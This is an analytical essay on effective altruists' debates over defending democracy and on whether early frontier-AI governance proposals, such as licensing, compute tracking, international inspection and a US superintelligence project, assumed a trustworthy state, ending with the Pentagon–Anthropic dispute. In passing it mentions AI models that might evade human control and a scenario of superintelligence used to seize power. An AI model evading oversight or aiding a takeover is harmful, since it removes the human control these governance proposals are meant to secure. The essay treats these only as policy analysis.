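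80,000 Hours' *Safeguarding liberal democracy* rates the problem "sometimes recommended", below the organisation's top priorities. Part of its case is that AI researchers in liberal democracies may give more weight to safety, because science there is less closely tied to the military. The profile also gives the opposite argument, that an authoritarian government faces less commercial pressure and could shut down a dangerous project more easily. On balance, 80,000 Hours thinks stronger liberal norms would probably be good for the long-run future, but it is unsure what one more person could add. It refers readers to its interview with Mike Berkowitz, who directs the Democracy Funders Network, a group of American donors.

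*Destabilization of the United States* gives a much more alarming assessment. It began as an entry in a 2022 competition that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, held to find new cause areas. The expanded version appeared in July 2024, the day after a gunman tried to kill Trump. It reports that Berkowitz estimated a 50% chance that American democracy would fail within about six years. That period runs until 2028, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

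The essay also argues that effective altruism is itself vulnerable to democratic backsliding. In a 2019 survey, 39% of effective altruists were American, and much of the movement's money came from Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Meta, a company that a hostile government could ruin. This is as much a reason for donors to diversify their investments as to defend democracy. The essay also counted Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune among the funds at risk, which he lost in November 2022 because of fraud at his own company.

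### Which parts of democracy?

Barnes and Buhl (2021) asked what effective altruists would be protecting. In *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions*, they divided liberal democracy into seven features and considered how more or less of each would affect the long-term future.

| Feature | What it means | What a low level might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive democracy | Elections are free and fair, and the results take effect peacefully | Competitive authoritarianism |
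| Accuracy | The voting system turns votes faithfully into winners | Gerrymandering |
| Responsiveness | Policy follows voters' preferences | Oligarchy |
| Participation | People vote and take part in other ways | Apathy |
| Voter competence | Voters are well informed and decide well | A misinformed public |
| Liberalism | Law and individual rights limit the government | Tyranny of the majority |
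| Inclusion | Most people have rights, and decisions take everyone's interests into account | Only men with property can vote |

They tentatively concluded that voter competence should be as high as possible, and that the other six features should be fairly high but not maximal, between 5 and 9 out of 10, partly because the features can conflict. If a majority wants to take away a minority's rights, a government can't be both fully responsive and fully liberal. Strong protection for free speech helps science, but it could also help dangerous knowledge spread.

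The scores are first guesses. Barnes and Buhl spent about three weeks on the work as interns at Rethink Priorities, and did not thoroughly assess how important, neglected or tractable any of the features is. The list of features is more useful because it helps show where people disagree. The Brexit referendum did well on participation and responsiveness, since a majority got the policy it voted for. A popular leader who packs the courts lowers liberalism but may raise responsiveness, at least for a while. People can therefore look at the same government and disagree about whether democracy is declining.

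The list also shows that a project can strengthen democracy without repairing the part that is failing. Voting reform, which 80,000 Hours mentions as an option, mainly improves accuracy. According to V-Dem, the largest decline in American democracy in 2025 was in the legislature's checks on the president, which fall under liberalism. Reformers reply that better voting rules would elect fewer extremists, who are most likely to attack those checks. That may be true, but the effect would take years to appear.

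### Is the field too crowded?

Both sides quote spending figures, but the figures measure very different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than $2 billion a year | US government spending on democracy abroad | A 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which Schonfeld cites |
| At most $15 million a year | The United Nations Democracy Fund | Schonfeld's calculation from about 50 grants of up to $300,000 |
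| $218 million in 2020 | The Open Society Foundations' budgets for democratic practice ($140.5 million) and human rights ($77.3 million) | The foundations' website, which Schonfeld cites |
| $6 billion in 2021–22 | American philanthropy for democracy | A projection by the Democracy Fund, which *Destabilization of the United States* cites |
| 278 to 1 | Money that fuels the American culture war, compared with money for reducing polarisation | A rough estimate in *Destabilization of the United States* |

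Schonfeld concluded that democracy promotion was largely neglected apart from work that served American foreign policy. Setting that work aside was generous to the proposal, since $2 billion a year is a lot of money whatever the motive. The Trump administration has since dismantled USAID, one of the agencies that spent this money, so the figure is out of date and the field outside the United States is probably less crowded than in 2020.

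The 278-to-1 ratio is much weaker evidence. It depends on assumptions such as how much campaign advertising counts as culture war, and *Destabilization of the United States* also gives a more cautious ratio of at least ten to one. The two American figures also can't refer to the same work, because $6 billion spent on reducing polarisation would imply an absurd $1.7 trillion spent on the culture war. Reducing polarisation must therefore be a small part of a large field. Opposing spending also doesn't make a field neglected, because opponents might simply outspend any extra dollar.

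In *Half the World Is Trying to Promote Democracy; Shouldn't EAs Help Animals?* (2026), Alene objects that if effective altruists moved to democracy work, farmed animals might have nobody left to help them. Alene's family, classmates and neighbours were all worried about American democracy, and large crowds were protesting a few blocks away. Hardly anyone was working to help farmed animals, and a large share of those who were doing so were effective altruists.

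One reply was that effective altruists can improve how other people spend their money without spending much of their own. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, has directed $56 million, probably mostly from donors who already cared about the climate. This is a good argument for a small research group, but it does not justify moving large sums or many careers.

Another reply was that every other cause depends on democracy. An activist in Uganda, for instance, cannot openly attack factory farming without risking the attention of the state. But as another reader pointed out, other causes also depend on food, water and the internet, and nobody treats those as priorities for that reason alone. The case for working on democracy depends on how much the danger to it has grown and how much one more person can reduce that danger. Alene accepted that democracy could help against poverty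 and existential risk, because most people want to escape poverty and want humanity to survive. The same argument does not extend to animals, since factory farming grew enormously while democracy was spreading.

### Does anything work?

Schonfeld's evidence, which came mostly from governments, suggested that election monitoring and aid conditional on reform are effective, while sanctions and military intervention are not. When a reader asked whether effective altruists could offer enough money to influence a state, Schonfeld cited a study of European Union aid that found small but noticeable improvements from increases such as $20 million to $25 million. A large foundation could afford the extra $5 million, but private money might achieve less because the EU can also offer trade and sometimes membership. Conditional aid is also no use in a rich country such as the United States.

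Research on civil society groups is thinner. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Which Pro-Democracy Initiatives Work?* points out that much of the research funded by democracy donors consists of surveys showing how bad the problem is. It compares this to counting infections without running clinical trials.

The most systematic attempt to do better is *What I Learned Trying to Find the Most Effective Democracy Charities* (2026), by the research director of Power for Democracies, a Berlin organisation that evaluates such groups. The organisation's researchers reviewed the evidence on about 35 tactics. They found reasonable support for nonviolent civil resistance, strategic litigation (lawsuits chosen for their wider effect) and campaigns for legal and judicial reform, and weaker support for participatory decision-making and for training journalists. Many other tactics had either no studies or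 only studies that measured short-term results in controlled settings.

Power for Democracies chose seven priority countries, then interviewed experts and had two people score each organisation separately. After nine months it made its first recommendations, for legal groups in Argentina and Turkey. It has not yet measured the effect of its recommendations, and admits that it still has to show how much its evaluations improve on donors' ordinary judgement.

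Hungary shows how hard it is to predict where money will help. It was one of the seven priority countries, but the researchers effectively paused work there when a new law threatened to restrict foreign funding. Orbán lost power in April 2026 anyway. A reader also questioned a recommendation of Freedom2Vote, a group that tries to raise turnout, because people who rarely vote have been among Trump's strongest supporters. Higher turnout increases participation in Barnes and Buhl's sense, but it may do nothing to stop a leader who attacks the courts.

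A more direct method is to donate to election campaigns. Thing of Things' *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025) recommends moderate Democrats in competitive districts and, for donors who care most about AI safety, two state legislators, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Each donor can give a federal candidate at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. This limit applies to billionaires too, so a few very rich donors can't use up this opportunity. Giving the maximum to everyone on the main list would cost $64,000.

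This is a clever answer to the crowding objection, although billionaires can still give unlimited sums to outside groups that support the same candidates. The post admits nobody knows how much it costs to change a vote, and when a reader asked how such a donation compares with buying malaria nets, there was no estimate. Without one, a donor who accepts everything the post says about Trump still has no reason to think a campaign is the best use of the money.

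### The cost of taking sides

One critic argued that effective altruists would add little to partisan fights over democracy and would lose their credibility as non-partisans, since the left can easily describe the far right as a threat to democracy and the right can say the same of the far left. Another commenter replied that refusing to consider partisan answers also decides the conclusion in advance. Both points are sound, and together they suggest that a partisan project needs unusually good evidence, which the field does not yet have.

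Others doubt that effective altruists are good at politics. They cite the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023, which involved people close to the movement. Thing of Things describes the 2022 congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist. He had outside support from a group tied to Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, which may have led voters to see him as a "crypto candidate" imposed on them. Defenders reply that campaigns also need people who read the data and will tell their own side unwelcome truths. They also point to successes in AI policy, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. But those successes came from persuading officials about a technical subject, which is a different skill from winning elections.

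Possible damage to AI policy is the most serious drawback of this work for anyone mainly concerned with existential risk. The federal government will make many of the decisions about advanced AI, and officials may stop listening to people they regard as opponents. Political donations in the United States are public, and Thing of Things advises people who could work in the Trump administration to take the job instead of donating, provided they don't help to weaken democracy. Some effective altruists could therefore work in government while others fund the opposition, but officials who learn of the donations may also distrust those who didn't donate.

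Many people also reject the diagnosis of democratic backsliding. Under the same post, a commenter argued that Trump's second term was good for American democracy. Like other defenders of the unitary executive theory, the commenter saw prosecutors and officials whom the president can't control as the real threat. The commenter also blamed Democrats for starting the politically motivated prosecutions, noted that Joe Biden had tried to cancel student debts without legal authority, and argued that Trump was only acting as Democrats had.

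The commenter is partly arguing for responsiveness over liberalism, and the Supreme Court has since accepted the argument's main legal claim about the heads of independent agencies. The argument is much less convincing about the rest of the record. Voters can control the executive without the president punishing law firms and broadcasters, and the commenter agreed that Trump's "attempted coup" had damaged democracy. Still, an organisation that calls its work neutral has to be able to explain that work to people who hold this view.

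### What effective altruists have funded

The clearest commitment came from Effektiv Spenden (2024), a German donation platform linked to effective altruism, which launched a "Defending Democracy" fund in February 2024. It was responding to events in January, when the news organisation Correctiv reported on a secret far-right meeting and more than two million people joined demonstrations. Effektiv Spenden labelled the fund "beta" because the evidence was weaker than for its other causes, and asked existing donors to give to it only on top of their usual donations.

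Effective altruists criticised several parts of the plan. Two co-founders of Effektiv Spenden also co-founded Power for Democracies, which the platform had helped to launch. One reader called this a huge conflict of interest and wanted a clear disclaimer. Others asked why the fund was limited to Germany. Staff replied that the available research was mostly German and that the limit was temporary. A colleague added that the fund might introduce new donors to effective giving, and that the platform could later guide them to better options. A critic compared this to "bait and switch" advertising.

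One commenter made a rough calculation of what the German limit might cost. The commenter put the chance of a president who was not committed to democracy at 50% in the United States, and the chance of a comparable party entering government in Germany at 0.5%. This made the American threat 100 times as likely. The commenter then multiplied by 4 for the larger population, divided by 2 because American donors might have paid anyway, and divided by 10 because the American field was more crowded:

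100 × 4 ÷ 2 ÷ 10 = 20

On these guesses, a euro would do about 20 times as much good in the United States. The guesses are rough, but the German one fits events so far. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) came second in the February 2025 election and did not enter government.

Some German politicians wanted to ban the AfD, and the state had placed it under surveillance. In the discussion of Effektiv Spenden's fund, a commenter argued that a neutral defender of democracy should sometimes defend the AfD's rights too. Another replied that the German constitution explicitly allows bans on parties that threaten the constitutional order. A fund that supports only the AfD's opponents can't easily claim to be neutral, even if it is right about the danger the party poses.

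Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies more than half of the money in effective altruism, according to Thing of Things, and most of that comes from Moskovitz. Its choices therefore matter more than anyone else's. In 2024, Effektiv Spenden listed it among the organisations that had given democracy "some (limited) attention", but democracy has not become one of its major programmes, unlike AI safety and biosecurity. Moskovitz's large political donations in 2016 were personal.

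Smaller groups have started work on their own. *How To Safeguard Democracy* (2026) was written by a co-founder of the Initiative for Safeguarding Democracy, which people in the movement set up to discuss strategy. Student leaders at Princeton, MIT, Michigan and Middlebury helped write *U.S. Democracy Preservation & Politics*, a course for university groups. It says that young effective altruists assume politics is a poor use of their time because nobody mentions it to them.

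### The dispute over the San Francisco conference

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global, the movement's main conference series, and its staff choose the content. After the San Francisco conference of 13–15 February 2026, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum alleged that CEA had not allowed any talks or events on democracy and had given its status as a US 501(c)(3) charity as the reason. The commenter, who had helped to organise a separate democracy event for attendees, suspected that the real reason was fear of angering the administration.

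The commenter has a good argument under American law. Charities of this kind may not support or oppose candidates, but they may discuss policy, so a talk on how courts resist pressure would be legal. The claim about CEA's motives is much weaker, because it is one person's inference. Someone in the same discussion reported second-hand that a person at CEA, who had not set the policy, attributed it to haste, not strategy.

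The organiser's published rules are narrower than the alleged ban. In June 2026, EA Global added a line to its code of conduct stating that it legally cannot host "partisan content such as fundraising or advocacy for political parties or candidates". The line does not rule out nonpartisan sessions on democracy, and the announcement does not mention San Francisco. The conference series had also covered the subject before. In *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, Lintz told readers about a talk on preserving US democracy at the October 2025 conference in New York.

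If CEA did exclude the subject in San Francisco, caution is an understandable reason. The administration has threatened universities and law firms, and an organisation that loses its charitable status can no longer offer donors a tax deduction. But an unexplained exclusion would also keep effective altruists from hearing the case against working on democracy, which many of them find persuasive. Some of the discussion has moved to events that CEA does not control, such as Jinesis Lab's *Democracy Defense Breakfast*, held alongside the 2026 London conference.

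## What kind of state did early proposals for governing frontier AI assume?

While effective altruists argued about whether to work on democracy, other researchers, many with ties to the movement, were designing ways to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In each of six influential texts from 2018 to 2024, a state or group of states gains new power over a dangerous technology. The safety of each plan therefore depends on who holds that power, whether they can use it well, and what would stop them from abusing it.

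### Watching everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) proposed the most extreme powers. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

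Atomic bombs turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could build one from glass, metal and a battery. Punishment would not deter everybody, and a few people in each million might destroy a city whatever happened to them. Bostrom argued that civilisation could survive such an invention only if states could stop nearly every individual in time. Other inventions might tempt states to strike first, and surviving those would require a global authority strong enough to restrain states.

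To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a necklace with cameras and microphones, AI software would analyse the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He put the cost at $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. He compared a country that refused to join because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it governed itself well otherwise.

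Bostrom called a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", and warned that if a bad ideology captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress". As a safeguard, he proposed "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate and each official sees only the information they need. He was unsure whether anyone could achieve this, and took no overall position on whether more surveillance would be good. He also suggested starting with modest steps, such as background checks in some laboratories.

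Bostrom argued that a well-intentioned project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a worse project, begun in a crisis, unnecessary. It would do so only if its safeguards outlasted its founders. If an abusive government had just a 1% chance of taking control each year, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%.

### The agenda that mentioned backsliding

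Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led a group at the Future of Humanity Institute that studied how to govern AI. The group had almost a dozen members in 2018, according to 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out the questions that the new field should study.

Dafoe listed "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. He thought surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could leave democracies "vulnerable to totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". He also noted that dictators had always needed officers willing to carry out repression, and that autonomous weapons could remove this check.

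Yet Dafoe described questions about domestic politics as "generally less relevant to short timelines", such as human-level AI arriving within ten years. This makes sense if institutions change slowly, but V-Dem's democracy score for the United States fell 24% in 2025 alone. One reason he gave for studying domestic politics, that it shapes the American and Chinese governments, also applies to short timelines. If advanced AI arrives soon, there is less time to replace a bad government before it gains control of the technology.

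Dafoe described four kinds of international agency, from weakest to strongest. The first would set safety standards. The second would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Trade Organization do in their fields. The third could enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would control the technology directly, like the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed after the Second World War. He also asked how to build a government that could not slide into totalitarianism. He pointed to elections, independent courts and federalism as the usual defences, and wanted the field to recruit political scientists who already studied them. Because he was writing a research agenda, he could reasonably leave the answers to others.

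### Licences and chips

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) doubted that voluntary rules could control models that might help people make biological weapons or that might evade human control. They proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and let a supervisory authority investigate companies and fine those that broke the rules.

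Some early proposals suggested licences for the riskiest models. A company might need one to release a model, as drug companies need approval to sell a medicine. It might need another to train the model, because someone could steal it before release. The United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for laboratories that handle certain dangerous germs.

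Such a regulator would need enough experts to judge what the companies told it. Anderljung and colleagues feared that it would otherwise come to serve the industry, and suggested remedies such as rotating staff and making officials wait before taking jobs with the companies. They were much less specific about political pressure. They wrote that the power had "real potential for abuse at the hand of narrow political interests" and could also be abused by corrupt or authoritarian regimes, and they asked what checks would reduce this danger. They did not choose an agency to hold the power.

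Licences are easy to abuse because a refusal can look like ordinary caution. Orbán's government used its power over licences and contracts to get the editor of Origo fired. An administration could similarly delay approving a model from an AI company whose owner funded the opposition, and say that the model was unsafe. If the safety evidence were secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was true.

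A regulator also has to know who is training what. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed tracking computing power, or "compute", to find out. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide. A few companies dominate key steps in making the chips, and chips are much easier to withhold than data or software. Governments could keep an international register of chips and require cloud companies to report large training runs. More ambitious options include chips that an authority can control remotely, and systems that start a risky training run only if several parties approve.

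Belfield, who had called Trump a global catastrophic risk in 2016, was one of the main contributors to the paper by Sastry and colleagues. They define a "policymaker" as an "(ideally legitimate)" authority, but a chip register would also help an illegitimate authority find its opponents' servers. They list the concentration of power among the risks of their approach. Their safeguards include leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy, reviewing the controls regularly and setting legal and procedural limits on them. They also disagree among themselves about which controls would be desirable.

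Requiring several parties to approve a training run is the most useful of these ideas against an abusive government, as long as that government can't control all the parties. If they were all American agencies, a single president might be able to control them. Parties in different countries would be much harder to control, but any of them could block a run for selfish reasons.

### Inspectors from abroad

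*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies through which countries could cooperate: a scientific commission modelled on the UN's climate panel, an organisation to set safety standards, a partnership to share access to AI, and a joint safety research project.

The standards organisation could rely on countries' own reports, review their regulations as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, or inspect large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Countries that joined might gain access to chips or advanced AI. Members might also refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, as states ban flights from places that fail aviation standards.

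This plan gives less power to any one government, but the organisation could do little unless governments admitted its inspectors and enforced its rules at home. Ho and colleagues worried about slow negotiations, secret cheating and the loss of state secrets. They also wanted a "clear buffer" between the commission's scientists and politicians. Countries that already trusted one another might form a club first, which would speed up decisions but make it harder to persuade others to join later.

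### A government project

The boldest plan was for the state to build the technology itself. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running a national AI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. They would try to build superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, which Aschenbrenner expected to be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first.

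Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not keep superintelligent systems safe from Chinese spies, and that competition would push them to neglect safety. He warned that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might even be able to overthrow the government, but argued that the courts, checks and balances, and "generals refusing to follow illegal orders" had restrained the American state for centuries. He thought the country would need the government to take charge "regardless of the Administration". He published this five months before the 2024 election, when V-Dem's score for the United States had still not recovered from its fall during Trump's first term.

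His argument against chief executives also weakens his case for trusting presidents. He wrote that a chief executive would not need employees' help to stage a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president who controlled the project might not need soldiers' help either. Generals can stop an illegal order by refusing it only if the president needs them to carry it out, and Dafoe had already warned that autonomous weapons might remove that need.

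Aschenbrenner's best reply is that somebody will control superintelligence, and that a constitutional government is safer than a company. He also presented the project mainly as a prediction. He wanted the Senate to confirm its senior officials and hoped allied democracies would provide further checks. He wasn't confident that the government would be competent and complained that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks would operate.

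### Did the warnings change the designs?

| Proposal | Who holds the power | What they must be able to do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | National police and a global authority | Watch everyone and restrain states | Several independent parties must agree |
| Dafoe | Undecided, perhaps an international agency | Set limits on AI and possibly enforce them | Elections, courts and divided powers, with details left to research |
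| Anderljung and colleagues | A national regulator, not yet chosen | Judge models and refuse licences | Rules against industry influence; protection from politicians left open |
| Sastry and colleagues | Mostly governments | Track chips and restrict their use | Limits on scope, privacy protection and shared control |
| Ho and colleagues | International bodies and their member states | Agree on standards and perhaps inspect data centres | Separation of scientists from politicians |
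| Situational Awareness | The US government | Build superintelligence and keep it secure | The existing constitution, Senate confirmation and allies |

The warnings changed some of the designs. Bostrom's requirement that several parties agree, and the similar controls on training runs that Sastry and colleagues described, would directly limit what one bad government could do. Anderljung and colleagues raised political abuse only near the end, under "Uncertainties and Limitations", and their licensing plan would look the same without that paragraph. This was reasonable, since a first proposal has to explain how a power would work before lawyers can decide how to limit it. But they also urged governments to act without waiting for certainty, and a government that receives the power first may have little interest in accepting limits later.

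Later proposals have kept much of the same structure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation with an international agency and a rule against selling advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. The "NPT" in the title refers to the 1968 treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper also suggests a joint project between the United States and its allies, which might be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or by big technology companies.

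*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) departs further from Aschenbrenner. It argues that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" and that a national project would need strong oversight of its own. But it also treats speed as essential because of competition with China, and that urgency gives officials an excuse to avoid oversight.

### Five assumptions

Together, the proposals rely on five assumptions about the state. Each can fail without a dictatorship.

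| Assumption | Who relies on it most | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New governments keep their predecessors' commitments | Ho and colleagues | A new president leaves the agreement |
| Officials understand the technology | Anderljung and colleagues | Experts resign, or never join |
| Agencies follow the evidence rather than political orders | Anderljung and colleagues, Sastry and colleagues | A leader fires a regulator over an unwelcome decision |
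| Governments obey the courts | Situational Awareness | Officials delay or evade a ruling |
| Democratic allies trust each other | Situational Awareness, Ho and colleagues | An ally fears losing access to chips |

These writers drew on the history of nuclear weapons, but two of their examples give reasons to doubt two of the assumptions, even though American democracy was not backsliding in either case. Dafoe cited the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a success, but President George W. Bush lawfully withdrew from it in 2002, after an ordinary change of government. Aschenbrenner's model for an alliance was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Three years later, Congress passed a law that largely ended the sharing of nuclear secrets, and close cooperation did not resume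 until 1958.

Supporters of the unitary executive theory also dispute the assumption of agency independence. They want regulators to answer to the president, in which case the impartiality of licensing would depend on the president.

Some plans need only a few of these assumptions. A national licensing system, for instance, depends little on allies. If a plan needed all five, and each independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about one in three (0.8^5). But the assumptions are unlikely to be independent under backsliding, because a leader who replaces experts with loyalists can damage both an agency's competence and its impartiality, and may be more willing to defy the courts. The chance that all five hold could then be closer to 80%, but if one failed, the others would be less likely to make up for it.

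### Had the government carried out its earlier AI policies?

The best evidence about the state's competence came out in the same year as the licensing proposal. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho examined whether the US government had carried out three binding AI policies: the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders from Trump's first term, on American leadership in AI and on the government's own use of it. From public information, they could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements.

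Some of these requirements were simple, such as publishing plans or lists of the ways agencies used AI. Testing whether a new model could help someone design a virus would be far harder. The study could miss unpublished work by agencies, so the true figure may be higher. But in a white paper on the same policies, Lawrence, Cui and Ho thought the results suggested "a leadership vacuum and capacity gap".

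Agencies' compliance later improved. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a follow-up published in January 2025, only 12% of the agencies covered by the earlier order on AI leadership had published the plans it required. By October 2024, 86% of a group of large agencies had published the compliance plans that the Biden administration required. The two figures are not fully comparable because the second covers only large agencies, which have more staff. The improvement suggests that agencies can follow AI policy when the White House insists on it, which would make their performance depend partly on who wins elections.

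The government was short of specialists too. TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* reports that fewer than 3% of more than 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016 explicitly asked for AI skills. Many of those jobs would not have needed AI skills, so the figure is only a rough sign of the shortage.

### Where the assumptions came from

Nuclear arms control was a natural model because chips, like enriched uranium, are physical, hard to make and possible to count. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the comparison. Arms control also seemed to show that good government was not essential, since the United States reached agreements with the Soviet Union, a dictatorship.

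Unlike uranium, AI can help a government watch its critics, predict what they will do and persuade their supporters. Nuclear inspectors mainly check that a country isn't secretly making weapons, so an AI agency that copied them might find nothing wrong with a government that used AI only against its own people.

The proposals also came from a small group of people. Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield and Robert Trager co-wrote all three papers on licensing, compute and international institutions, so the papers are not three independent judgements. Many of the authors worked in Oxford, London or Washington, close to governments that wanted their advice, and nine of the 24 authors of *Frontier AI Regulation* had ties to AI companies. People in such positions had good reason to worry about foreign rivals, reckless companies and slow officials, and may therefore have thought less about a hostile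 government at home. This is a guess, but it fits the fact that they wrote much more about industry's influence on regulators than about politicians' influence on them.

Governments were also unusually receptive in 2023, which gave researchers with a practical plan good reason to offer it then. The US Senate held a hearing on AI rules in May, and leading companies made safety commitments to the White House in July. Biden signed a long executive order on AI in October. In November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. Anderljung and colleagues cited a poll in which 70% of Americans supported having a regulator approve some AI systems in advance.

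Their optimism about Washington is harder to defend. When the licensing paper appeared in July 2023, Trump had tried to overturn his election defeat only two and a half years earlier, and he was already the clear favourite for the next Republican nomination.

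## Have governments acted as those proposals assumed, and what are the alternatives?

Donald Trump won that nomination and then the presidency. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. The proposals for governing frontier AI assumed that states would keep commitments, understand the technology, follow evidence, obey courts and trust their allies. Governments have since met some of these expectations and failed to meet others, and democratic decline explains only some of the failures.

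### Commitments that change with elections

Trump's revocation of Biden's order, which ended American companies' reporting duty, was lawful, and the Republican platform had promised it. Biden had issued the order on his own authority, so the next president could cancel it. Less than two years later, the Trump administration partly reversed course with a new order that asks companies to show the government powerful models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The framework for testing these models is voluntary, and the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

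The European Union put its rules in a statute, the AI Act, which is harder to undo. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, while critics saw a concession to industry. The elected European Parliament and the member governments both approved the delay, so it was ordinary lawmaking. The delay did not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

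American state AI laws have lasted better than federal AI policy. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state regulation of AI. California then passed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federalism worked here as Dafoe hoped, although it protects only rules that a state can write and enforce.

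### Who tests the models?

Biden's government set up an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation, pro-science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported. The centre's new tasks include voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the change as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name.

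That reading was reasonable at first. In autumn 2025 the centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But in November 2026 ABC News reported (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. The centre belongs to an executive department, so the president has the authority to direct it. It is more serious that the centre stopped publishing, because outsiders can no longer check whether its judgements follow from its tests.

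Britain's equivalent fared better. A Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work, but the institute still tests models and publishes research. It began without legal power to demand access to models, so its success depends partly on companies' goodwill.

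### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was a much harder test of whether officials act on evidence or on political orders. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

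On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The label lets the government exclude suppliers that could expose it to spying or sabotage, and Rosen (2026) called its use against an American company unprecedented. After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

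The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument about democracy, which is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, making a similar point, that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and not to "a tech company".

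The argument in Anthropic's favor is that its restrictions were only contract terms. Judge Rita Lin found that the company had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. It therefore could not switch the model off during an operation. It had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. She relied mainly on the government's own conduct. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company afterwards. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

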